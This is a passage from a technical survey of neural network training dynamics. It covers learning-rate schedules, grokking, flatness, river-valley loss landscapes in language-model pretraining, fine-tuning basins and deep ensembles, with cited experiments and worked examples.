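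They also varied the schedule for a speech recognition model. Averaging helped substantially when the learning rate stayed high, but made almost no difference when it fell to zero. Replacing the falling learning rate with averaging gave worse results on every task except medical image reconstruction, where the results varied a lot between runs. Averaging is still used in large-scale training. The language model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, and it performed better than any of the six.

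### Long training at a high learning rate

Comparing runs after the noise has gone gives a cleaner test of late movement. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, Ren, Ma and Ying (2024) trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. From epoch 200 onwards, they branched off copies of this run, lowered the learning rate of each copy to 0.01, and trained each for another 1,000 epochs.

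The main run's training loss levelled off after about 500 epochs. From then on, branching later had no clear effect on a branch's training loss but led to lower test loss. Every branch ran for the same 1,000 epochs at the low learning rate, so the difference came from the extra epochs at the high rate. The improvement was hard to see during the main run, where test loss was only loosely related to progress, but it became visible in the branches once the learning rate was lowered.

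This is the most direct support for the fourth claim in an ordinary image classifier, but it comes from one kind of network on one dataset. Ren and colleagues describe the test loss, which can fall while the number of mistakes stays the same. Longer training also does not help at every learning rate. In the low-rate runs of Das and colleagues, it did not make up for a poor start.

Ren and colleagues plotted the loss along the two directions that accounted for about 78% of the variance in the runs' movement. The training loss had a long valley floor, and the test loss had a single lowest point beside it. The main run travelled along the floor and approached that point. A two-dimensional plot can hide a lot about a network with millions of weights, but this one suggests that many points on the floor fit the training data equally well, and that training at a high learning rate moves the weights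 to one that also fits new data.

#### Three phases in a simple model

Ren and colleagues proved a version of this mechanism for a model that predicts α · x, where α = ‖w‖^γ w. The vector w holds the weights, ‖w‖ is its length, and γ ≥ 0 stands in for the depth of a network. The model has more weights than training examples, so the data leave some directions of α undetermined. Training has three phases:

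1. **Approach.** At a high learning rate η, the gradient is stronger than the noise and the weights reach the valley floor. In the directions that the data determine, the run forgets its starting point exponentially fast.
2. **Drift.** The learning rate stays high and the training loss only fluctuates. Label noise pushes the weights along the floor towards the solution with the shortest weight vector, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η².
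3. **Decay.** The learning rate falls, and the weights settle quickly at a nearby point on the floor. Performance on new data then depends on how far the drift had gone.

The model has the same slow time scale as the general theory of drift along the valley floor. In a small example with five coefficients, four training examples each determine one of the first four, so any value of the fifth fits the data. If the fifth coefficient's true value is 0.5 and it is at 3 when the run reaches the floor, the test loss is ½ · (3 − 0.5)² ≈ 3.1. The drift then shrinks the coefficient past 0.5, where the test loss is zero, and on towards 0, where it is 0.125. The drift shortens the weight vector, which improves predictions only to the extent that a short vector is close to the truth.

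### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest example of a network improving after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. In the best-known run, it trained on half of the equations and fitted them almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at close to a million steps. In between, the loss on the unseen equations rose for a long time before it fell.

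The wait depends strongly on the amount of data. In an experiment on combining permutations of five objects, when the network was trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With much more data, performance on seen and unseen equations improved at about the same time. The long delay is typical of training sets that are only just large enough, so grokking is only a limited guide to training in general.

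#### Rival explanations

One explanation is Millidge's idea that the weights spread randomly into flatter parts of the low-loss region. Power and colleagues found that adding noise helped, and similarly suggested that the noise might lead the optimizer to flatter minima.

A second explanation is steady drift under weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, compared the training and test loss at different sizes of the weight vector. The training loss is high for small weights and low for all larger ones (an L shape), while the test loss is low only in a middle range (a U shape). A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at once, but its test loss stays high until its weights shrink into that range. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the usual settings of Power and colleagues, weight decay alone would halve the weights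 in about 700 steps. With a hundredth of the weight decay, this would take about 70,000 steps. Guided by this account, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

As a third explanation, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that a network first enters a basin that memorizes the training data and later moves to one that generalizes. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It ranks solutions by their degeneracy, which is roughly how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

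The measure of degeneracy is the local learning coefficient, written here as ℓ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights around a solution where the loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^ℓ

up to a logarithmic factor, where C is a constant. A single weight w is enough to illustrate this. If the loss is w², the allowed range has length 2√ε, and ℓ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and ℓ is ¼. For ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the solution with the lower coefficient has ten times as much room. For an ordinary statistical model with d weights, ℓ is d/2.

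If two basins fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable under the Bayesian posterior by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples, a coefficient lower by one makes a basin about 1,000 times as probable. This determines which basin a Bayesian sampler would visit more often, but not how or when SGD would reach it.

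#### Measurements that separate them

Power and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise from sampling batches, still generalized to some extent when they saw a large share of the equations. This suggests that random spreading is not the whole cause of grokking. Noise helped, but weight decay helped much more, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most other changes.

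*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes grokking as a delayed escape from a plateau. A statistical test on the network's hidden activity indicated that the plateau had become unstable within about 40 steps, but the network took thousands of steps to leave it. Across six levels of weight decay, the wait was proportional to the weight decay to the power −1.23, so doubling the weight decay cut the wait by a factor of about 2.3. None of the three runs without weight decay escaped, but they were too few and too short to rule out escape without it. The best-known run of Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay and generalized after close to a million steps. Weight decay therefore determines how long the wait is in the usual setup, but something slower can also produce grokking.

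In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking, or delayed generalization, in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Linear regression with squared error has no separate basins, because the loss does not rise along the straight line between any two solutions. Delayed generalization therefore does not require crossing from one basin to another, although such crossings may happen in neural networks.

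Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They estimated the local learning coefficient from the training data alone. It rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen equations rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. The fall is what we would expect if the networks were moving to more degenerate solutions.

The theory does not yet predict this fall. For a network of this size, Cullen and colleagues' formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for a memorizing solution in which only the last layer has learned, and about 81,000 for a typical solution in which both layers have learned. The second figure is higher because it counts the weights of both layers, and Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network can lie below it. The evidence that the generalizing solution is more degenerate is therefore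 the measured fall. We also cannot tell from a falling coefficient whether the run crossed a barrier or moved along a connected valley floor.

Fan and colleagues found that basin volume shrinks during grokking, but this does not rule out a falling coefficient and a move to a more degenerate solution. Volume at a fixed loss depends on the scale of the weights, whereas rescaling the weights does not affect the coefficient.

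Together, these measurements favor steady drift, caused mainly by weight decay in the standard experiments. Grokking supports the claim that movement late in training can improve a network, but that movement doesn't have to be a random search.

### Is flatness a good guide to performance on new data?

Many accounts of the slow phase assume that flat solutions do better on new data. According to Izmailov and colleagues, Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that none of the known definitions of sharpness could explain generalization by itself. The main objection is that curvature can change while the predictions stay the same. In the two-weight network with ab = 1, for example, the total curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

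Flatness also doesn't reliably predict how well networks do on new data when their predictions differ. Chaudhari and colleagues (2017) designed a training method that seeks wide valleys. Izmailov and colleagues reported that its solutions were wider than those of SGD but did about equally well on new data. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, networks trained on more images had smaller basins and much better test accuracy. In the grokking runs of Cullen and colleagues, the total curvature and the local learning coefficient moved together until the end of the grokking transition. After accuracy had levelled off, the coefficient kept falling while the curvature began to rise.

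Defenders of flatness have several replies.

- **Better measures.** Some researchers have adjusted curvature so that rescaling whole layers does not change it, though this covers only some of the possible changes. The local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. If w² becomes (10w)², for example, the volume shrinks tenfold at every ε, but ℓ is still ½. The coefficient is a measure of degeneracy, however, so its success does not vindicate curvature.
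- **Fairer comparisons.** Dinh's objection applies to any two networks with the same predictions, including ones that training would rarely produce. Weight decay, for example, pushes the network with ab = 1 towards (1, 1) and away from (10, 0.1). Stochastic weight averaging compares two points in the same basin of the same network, and there the flatter point did better.
- **A shared cause.** In the model of Ren and colleagues, the valley is flatter where the weight vector is shorter, and short vectors tend to predict well. Flatness and good predictions then go together although neither causes the other.

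Much of the objection still holds if the third reply is right. If short weight vectors make solutions both flatter and better, flatness is a useful sign of a better solution in runs where that link holds, but making a solution flatter by some other means won't necessarily improve it.

### A large step can help in the first pass

High learning rates can help without a slow phase. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) analyze a linear model in which one pass through the data is enough for them to help. The training points and their order are fixed, so there are no random batches, and a linear model has no separate minima to move between.

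Each input has one useful coordinate and d irrelevant ones. The useful coordinate has variance S, and each irrelevant one has variance 1. With a single training example whose label is 1, one SGD step from zero at learning rate η gives

training error = ((S + d)η − 1)²

test error = (Sη − 1)² + dη²

A model that always predicts zero has a training error and a test error of 1. With S = 100 and d = 1,000, a learning rate of 1/1,100 fits the example exactly, but the test error is still 0.83. A learning rate ten times as large lowers the test error to 0.09 and raises the training error to 81.

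The two errors differ so much because the weights learned from the training example match its own irrelevant coordinates perfectly. Those coordinates contribute so much to its prediction that a small step is enough to reach the label, which leaves the weight on the useful coordinate far too small. On a new example, the irrelevant coordinates are random and their contributions largely cancel. A larger step gives the useful coordinate about the right weight, but it far overshoots the label on the training example.

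Ranade and Sahai found the same pattern with 100 examples, S = 100 and d = 50,000. By their formulas, one pass at a learning rate of 0.0002 lowers the test error from 1 to about 0.07 and raises the training error to about 24. The standard solution that fits all the examples exactly has a test error of about 0.70. They call the combination of low test error and high training error after one pass "benign misfitting", and the "fourth quadrant" is its place on a chart of the two errors.

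On a second pass at the same rate, each SGD update multiplies the error on its example by about −9, so that error grows with every visit, and the test error gets worse too. A rate low enough to be stable over many passes steadily lowered the training error but barely improved the test error.

The model is linear and highly simplified, so it does not explain the VGG-11 runs, in which hundreds of repeated passes at a high rate helped. But it shows that better test results at a high learning rate are not enough to establish a slow search along the valley floor. Ren and colleagues' branches are stronger evidence because they started after the training loss had levelled off and differ only in how long the late, high-rate training lasted.

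## Does the picture fit the training of language models?

An image classifier can fit all its training examples, and the slow phase is then a search among solutions with almost the same training loss. During pretraining, the long first period of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Many tokens are unpredictable, so the loss cannot reach zero, and it is usually still falling slowly when the run stops. Language models therefore also have a fast phase and a slow phase, but their slow phase continues to lower the training loss.

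### A valley with a sloping floor

Wen, Li and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) that the loss landscape of pretraining is a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. They define the river as a curve through weight space along which the gradient is always aligned with the flattest direction of the loss, the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The loss curves much more sharply in all other directions, and the river changes direction only slowly. By contrast, the average gradient is zero on the valley floors of overparameterized networks.

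Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, give an example with two weights. They take the network whose best solutions lie on the curve ab = 1 and add a term that slopes along that curve:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² + log(1 + e^(−a))

The first term creates the steep walls. The second falls slowly as a grows, from 0.31 at a = 1 to 0.13 at a = 2 and 0.007 at a = 5. The weights quickly get close to the curve and then move along it towards larger a.

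A sloping floor also changes how the speed of the slow phase depends on the learning rate. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it and a(y) is now the steepness of the walls. If SGD noise with variance σ² acts on x, averaging over the jitter gives

average change in y per step ≈ −η c′(y) − (η²σ²/4) · a′(y)/a(y)

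The first term is ordinary descent along the floor, and the second is the noise drift towards flatter places. Halving the learning rate doubles the time descent needs to cover a given distance, but quadruples the time noise drift needs. In the valley with a(y) = 1 + y², at y = 2 and η = 0.01, a slope of 0.002 moves the weights as fast as the noise does. If the slope is smaller than this and the valley gets flatter uphill, noise can push the weights uphill.

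### The cost of bouncing between the walls

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river, but it also makes them bounce higher up the walls. In the two-weight valley with a level floor, noise with a standard deviation of 1 added η/4 to the average loss, however steep the walls were. At a small learning rate, noise of size σ likewise adds ησ²/4 in each steep direction. The curvature cancels, because steeper walls raise the loss more per unit of distance but also keep the weights closer to the river. With d weights, d − 1 directions are steep, and the total is

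excess loss ≈ (d − 1)ησ²/4

Wen and colleagues proved that the average loss of SGD is the loss at a point on the river plus an excess of this form. (Their constant is twice as large because their proof omits the factor ½ from the quadratic loss.) After k steps, that point is about as far along the river as pure descent would get in time ηk. The proof assumes a small learning rate, a straight river, and noise that is equally strong in all steep directions and absent along the river.

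An example shows how the excess can hide progress. Suppose that the river starts at a loss of 3 and has a slope of 0.01, and that 400 steep directions with curvature 1 each have noise of size 0.1. The excess loss is then equal to the learning rate. After 5,000 steps:

- A run with η = 0.1 has descended the river to 2.95, but its measured loss is 3.05.
- A run with η = 0.01 has reached only 2.995, but its measured loss is 3.005.

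The faster run looks worse even though it is ten times as far along. If its learning rate drops to 0.01, the bouncing shrinks within a few hundred steps and the measured loss falls to about 2.96.

Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly over the last 10% to 20%. The loss usually falls slowly during the constant period and drops sharply once the decay begins. The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, so engineers must choose the length of the run in advance. With a constant rate, they can continue the main run for as long as they like and start a decay whenever they need a finished model.

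### Experiments on the river valley account

Wen and colleagues looked for the walls directly. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. On the straight line between these two checkpoints, the loss dipped and then rose again, as it would between points on opposite walls. They also branched off a run at 20 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate over the next 5 billion. Along the line from the start to the end of this branch, the loss fell smoothly. Neither line had a barrier, so the model stayed in one basin over this period. Noisy training in an ordinary bowl would also produce the dip, so the experiment is good evidence of bouncing but weak evidence of a sloping river.

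Their larger experiments trained LLaMA-style language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They lowered the learning rate over the last 10% of each training budget, then raised it again and continued training from the resulting weights. One such run produced models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, with validation losses within 0.006 of those from separate cosine-schedule runs of matching length.

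The schedule also affected later training. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 50 billion tokens under a cosine schedule and again under a constant-then-decay schedule, then continued both models for another 50 billion tokens under each schedule. The models that began with the constant-then-decay schedule, which kept the rate high for most of the first half, ended with lower loss whichever schedule came next. Two rounds of the cosine schedule ended with a validation loss about 0.04 higher than two rounds of constant-then-decay. This is the expected result if a high rate carries the weights farther along the river.

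The close match with the separate cosine runs is harder to explain. By 50 billion tokens, the learning rates of the constant-then-decay run add up to about 1.7 times those of a cosine run with the same peak and final learning rates. If progress along the river were proportional to this sum, the constant-then-decay run should have reached a clearly lower loss, but the losses were nearly equal.

#### Averaging and longer training

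In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using extra data. They trained a model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps at a constant learning rate. From this checkpoint, they decayed the learning rate in four separate runs on different data and averaged the final weights. They also trained one model on all the same data for 52,800 steps, decaying the learning rate at the end.

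Every averaged model had lower validation loss than the models that went into it, so the branches had almost certainly ended in the same basin. The single long run did better than all the averages. A river would produce this result, because averaging cancels the bouncing of the four branches, but each has traveled only a short way from the shared checkpoint, while the long run has gone much farther. Dremov and colleagues also considered that the averaged models might have underfitted the data.

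The shape of the decay involved a similar trade-off. Dremov and colleagues trained nine copies with different data orders for each shape and split the gap to a better model into two parts:

average loss of the copies − loss of the better model = (loss of the averaged copy − loss of the better model) + (average loss of the copies − loss of the averaged copy)

The first term on the right, the bias, measures how far the center of the copies still is from the better solution. The second, the variance, measures how much their spread adds to the loss. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer gave lower bias but more variance. The best shapes lay in between, such as a linear decay starting at 70% of the constant rate.

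#### Schedule-free training and momentum

Song and colleagues tested whether the sudden drop disappears when the optimizer averages out the bouncing. They trained a model with 124 million weights using AdamW, and another using a schedule-free version of AdamW, whose output is a running average of the weights. At regular checkpoints they ran a short learning-rate decay with AdamW, starting from a small rate, which removes bouncing but makes little progress along the river. The loss dropped sharply for the AdamW run but hardly changed for the schedule-free run. With poorly chosen momentum values, a short decay helped the schedule-free method too.

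This is better evidence for the account than the drop alone, because the same short decay had different effects on runs that should have had different amounts of bouncing. Song and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which removing the part of each update along the steepest directions did not harm learning. Movement across the valley therefore seems unnecessary for learning once the weights are near the river.

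Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied momentum in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, and the parameter β sets how slowly old gradients fade from that average. They proved that, on a river that is nearly flat and turns slowly, momentum raises the largest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9. At a given learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along the river, so it should help mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

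One test of the two-phase picture used a model with about 20 million weights, trained with SGD on short children's stories. Decaying the learning rate over the last 15% of the run removed the bouncing before the losses were compared.

| β | Training loss, learning rate 0.1 | Training loss, learning rate 1 | Validation loss, learning rate 0.1 | Validation loss, learning rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
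| 0 | 1.867 | diverged | 2.066 | diverged |
| 0.9 | 1.843 | 1.594 | 2.065 | 1.781 |
| 0.95 | 1.840 | 1.602 | 2.073 | 1.783 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, momentum made little difference. At 1, training was possible only with momentum, and the loss was much lower. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to the largest stable learning rates rises by a factor of about 4.6 between β = 0 and β = 0.9, while the formula gives 19. They attribute the difference to SGD noise and to the river's bends and curvature. With Adam, the largest stable rate also rose with momentum at first, but fell again as β approached 1.

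### Predictable and unpredictable words

Why would a language model's landscape have one gentle direction among so many steep ones? Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the text. To test this, they used an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and a simple model that learns a separate score for every pair of city and name. At the best solution, the total curvature of one city's loss is

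1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its names. If 99% of residents share one name and the rest share another, the curvature is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9. Predictable facts correspond to flat directions and uncertain choices to steep ones. There are many flat directions here, so Wen and colleagues generalize the river to a surface with more than one dimension.

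They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences of this kind, with a constant or a falling learning rate. The falling rate lowered the loss more for cities with less predictable names (a rank correlation of 0.39). The constant rate gave a slightly lower average loss on the highly predictable cities. The correlation is moderate and the sentences are very simple, but the result fits the idea that a high learning rate is good for learning firm facts, while a low rate is needed to get the probabilities of uncertain words right.

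### Does the sudden drop require a river?

A much simpler theory, non-smooth convex optimization, also predicts the characteristic loss curve. It studies bowl-shaped losses whose slope can change abruptly, and *ScheduleFree+* (2026) and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) both cite work that derives the curve's shape from it. A convex loss has no separate basins or barriers, so the drop in loss during learning-rate decay does not by itself show that the landscape contains a winding river.

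*ScheduleFree+* also reports that lowering the learning rate linearly over the whole run consistently did better than a warmup-stable-decay schedule tuned for the same length. With the same peak, the learning rates in a linear decay add up to about half the total for a constant rate. A linear schedule may tolerate a higher peak, which would make up some of the difference. Even so, this result and the strong cosine runs of Wen and colleagues suggest that the sum of the learning rates is a poor guide to final loss.

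The evidence for bouncing is strong, since lowering the learning rate, averaging the weights and schedule-free training all reduce the extra loss it causes. The evidence that the weights descend a distinct river at a speed set by the learning rate is weaker, and the best of it comes from the experiments with momentum and with continued training.

### More than two stages

A slowly falling loss can hide several distinct periods of learning. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for them with the local learning coefficient, the measure of degeneracy that Cullen and colleagues applied to grokking. Their language model was a transformer with two layers and about 3 million weights, trained on a mixed collection of text. They identified stages as follows:

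1. Save many checkpoints during training.
2. At each one, run a noisy sampler that starts from the saved weights and is pulled back towards them. The more degenerate the landscape, the less the sampler's average loss rises above the starting loss, and the lower the estimated coefficient.
3. Smooth the curve of estimates and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary at each plateau, where the slope is close to zero.
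5. Check separately whether the model's predictions or internal structure changed between the boundaries.

This gave five stages.

| Steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common short phrases and begins to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that look back at earlier tokens, come to focus on the previous token |
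| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The two kinds of heads form an induction circuit, which lets the model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Parts of the circuit began to interact in the second stage, before predictions or attention measurably changed. The coefficient fell during the third stage, so the landscape did not always become less degenerate as the model learned new abilities.

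Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in another transformer, which had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between about steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, while its predictions on unusually large inputs got worse. Many weights in its last normalization layer shrank to zero over the same period. Late training can therefore improve a model on data like its training data while making it less reliable on other data.

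The stages are evidence against dividing training into one fast period and one uniform slow one. The boundaries between them were similar across random seeds and were not clear in curvature measurements of the regression model. But Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training, although it is defined only at a local minimum. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they leave it to future work to show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model. They also did not measure barriers, so it is unclear whether the model stayed in one basin or moved between several.

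### Basins in fine-tuning

Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights usually end in the same basin, as Neyshabur and colleagues showed for image classifiers in 2020. Juneja and colleagues later found counterexamples in text classification. Networks fine-tuned from the same language model could end in different basins, and networks in different basins used different strategies for the task. Kwok and colleagues also found that more pretraining sometimes makes fine-tuned copies less stable.

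Fine-tuning can move a language model away from its pretrained weights without creating a pronounced barrier between the two. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematical problems and saved it at 15 points between steps 50 and 20,000. They then tested models on the straight line between the original weights and each checkpoint. Accuracy on school mathematics problems changed smoothly along every line.

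Points partway along such a line can even be better than the end. In another experiment, Baumann and colleagues continued pretraining a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on ten kinds of text, with 512 consecutive batches of one kind at a time. After each block, they kept either the whole change in the weights or only 60% of it. Averaged over the ten kinds of text, keeping the whole change improved predictions by 0.386 bits per token, and keeping 60% improved them by 0.463. Training with a learning rate 60% as high improved them by 0.412, so smaller steps alone do not explain the advantage of keeping 60%. Training on one kind of text had moved the weights past the best point for the mixture without taking them over a barrier.

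Much longer training did produce barriers. Baumann and colleagues compared Qwen2.5, a general language model, with Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from it and trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens. For the versions with 7 billion weights, they tested a model whose weights were 40% of the way from the general model's to the coder's. It solved 18.2% of a set of programming problems, while the general model solved 63.4% and the coder 68.8%. It averaged 43.8% on general tests, against 68.8% for the general model and 65.1% for the coder. The versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights showed the same pattern.

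This can happen without the weights ever climbing over a barrier, because the straight line between two points can cross high loss even when a curved low-loss path connects them, as on the curve ab = 1. A language model that follows such a path for trillions of tokens could leave its original basin. Early commitment would then hold for copies trained separately for a short time, but the basin they share would keep changing as training continues.

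## What do deep ensembles show about the two phases?

If a training run visits many different solutions during the slow phase, after its loss has become low, its late checkpoints should disagree in their predictions about as much as networks trained separately from different random starts. Researchers made this comparison to find out why deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, work so well. They compared the networks in function space, which describes networks by their predictions instead of their weights.

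### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Give several networks of the same design their own random initial weights. The recommended number is five.
2. Train each network on the full training set, in its own random order.
3. For each new input, average the class probabilities from all the networks.

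Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random sample of the training data. A sample as large as the dataset, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. Random initializations and data orders made the networks differ enough without it, and every network could then learn from all the data.

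Averaging helps only if the members make different errors. The Brier score, a common measure of error, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use an exact relation:

ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of the members' predictions

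Suppose two networks classify a picture of a cat and give "cat" probabilities of 90% and 30%, with the rest going to "dog". Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50. The ensemble gives "cat" 60% and scores 0.32, so it gains 0.18, which is the variance of the predictions summed over the two classes. If both networks had given 60%, the ensemble would have gained nothing. The relation guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but the best member can do better, as the first network does here.

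Shared errors also limit how much adding members helps. If every pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, averaging K members multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. Five members with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 20% of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.9, five members reduce it only to 92%, and no number of members can bring it below 90%.

In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. They conclude that methods covering several basins consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. They also rate some single-network methods, which need much less computation, as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

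### Checkpoints of one run compared with separate runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) made the comparison in *Deep Ensembles* to explain why ensembles did better than many Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. They hypothesized that the popular Bayesian methods describe only the area around one solution, whereas separate training runs reach different functions. They used "mode" to mean a distinct function, so two networks in different basins that make the same predictions count as one mode.

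Fort and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used Adam for the CIFAR networks and SGD with momentum for the ImageNet network. They state that plain SGD gave the same results but do not show them.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares pairs of networks by the cosine similarity of their weights and by disagreement, the share of test images on which two networks predict different classes.

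Checkpoints from one run of the small network were similar by both measures. Separately trained networks had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, and their predictions disagreed much more, by about the same amount for every pair. Fort and colleagues also mapped the predictions in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Checkpoints from three runs formed three separate groups. The map is only an illustration because t-SNE does not preserve long distances, but the disagreement figures do not depend on it.

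Two checkpoints can have high cosine similarity and still be far apart, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vector, which grew during training in these networks. Networks sampled around one solution could also lie relatively far from it while making similar predictions. This fits the earlier finding that copies made at the commitment time end up far apart but in the same basin.

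Right angles between the weights of separate runs are weaker evidence than they seem that the runs learned different functions. Two long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, and reordering a network's hidden units changes the direction of its weight vector without changing its predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 15 adapters, small sets of extra weights for a pretrained model, to predict brain activity. The weight changes from different random seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Averaging adapters from different seeds gave almost no gain. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to whether networks will make a good ensemble.

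### Sampling around one solution

A run might have passed close to many different functions without visiting them. To check for this, Fort and colleagues generated new networks around each finished one in four ways:

- **Random directions.** Move the weights by various distances in a random direction.
- **Dropout.** Switch off a random part of the network.
- **Diagonal Gaussian.** Measure the mean and spread of each weight over the last part of training, then draw each weight independently from a bell curve with that mean and spread.
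- **Low-rank Gaussian.** Find the few directions in which the weights moved most over the last part of training, and draw random combinations of them.

The two Gaussian methods extend the slow phase's movement, because they use the range of weights the run covered late in training. On the map of predictions, networks from all four methods stayed near the run they came from and never overlapped with another run.

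#### Diversity against accuracy

Disagreement alone is a poor measure of useful diversity, because a badly damaged network also disagrees with the original. Fort and colleagues therefore divided a sampled network's disagreement with a reference network by the sampled network's error rate, and plotted the result against accuracy. They compared the results with two idealized cases.

In the first case, the two networks make unrelated errors. If their accuracies are a and b and there are C classes, then

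disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images.

In the second case, the sampled network is a damaged copy of the reference, in which each prediction has the same chance of changing to a random other class. The disagreement is then

disagreement = (C − 1)(a − b)/(Ca − 1)

where a is the accuracy of the reference and b that of the copy. If damage lowers the accuracy from 90% to 85%, the two disagree on only 5.6% of images, against 23.3% if their errors were unrelated. A copy as accurate as the original does not disagree with it at all.

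The sampled networks disagreed more only as they became less accurate, roughly as damaged copies would. Separately trained networks were highly accurate and disagreed much more, though still less than networks with unrelated errors would. The gap between the two groups was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

#### Ensembles, sampling and both together

Fort and colleagues then measured how much this diversity improved performance. On CIFAR-10, they compared a single medium network, an average over ten samples around it, an ensemble of separate runs, and an ensemble that also averaged over samples around each member. Sampling and ensembling each improved the results, but ensembling helped more, and combining them worked best. The same was true on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

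They also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the networks' predictions, which is zero if all the predictions are the same and grows as they differ more.

| Source of the networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
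| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Checkpoints from one run differed about 40% as much as separate runs did. A single run therefore moves noticeably in function space, but much less than a wide search would require. The two Gaussian methods, which use only the movement late in the run, gave even less variety.

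### Would a longer or more energetic search help?

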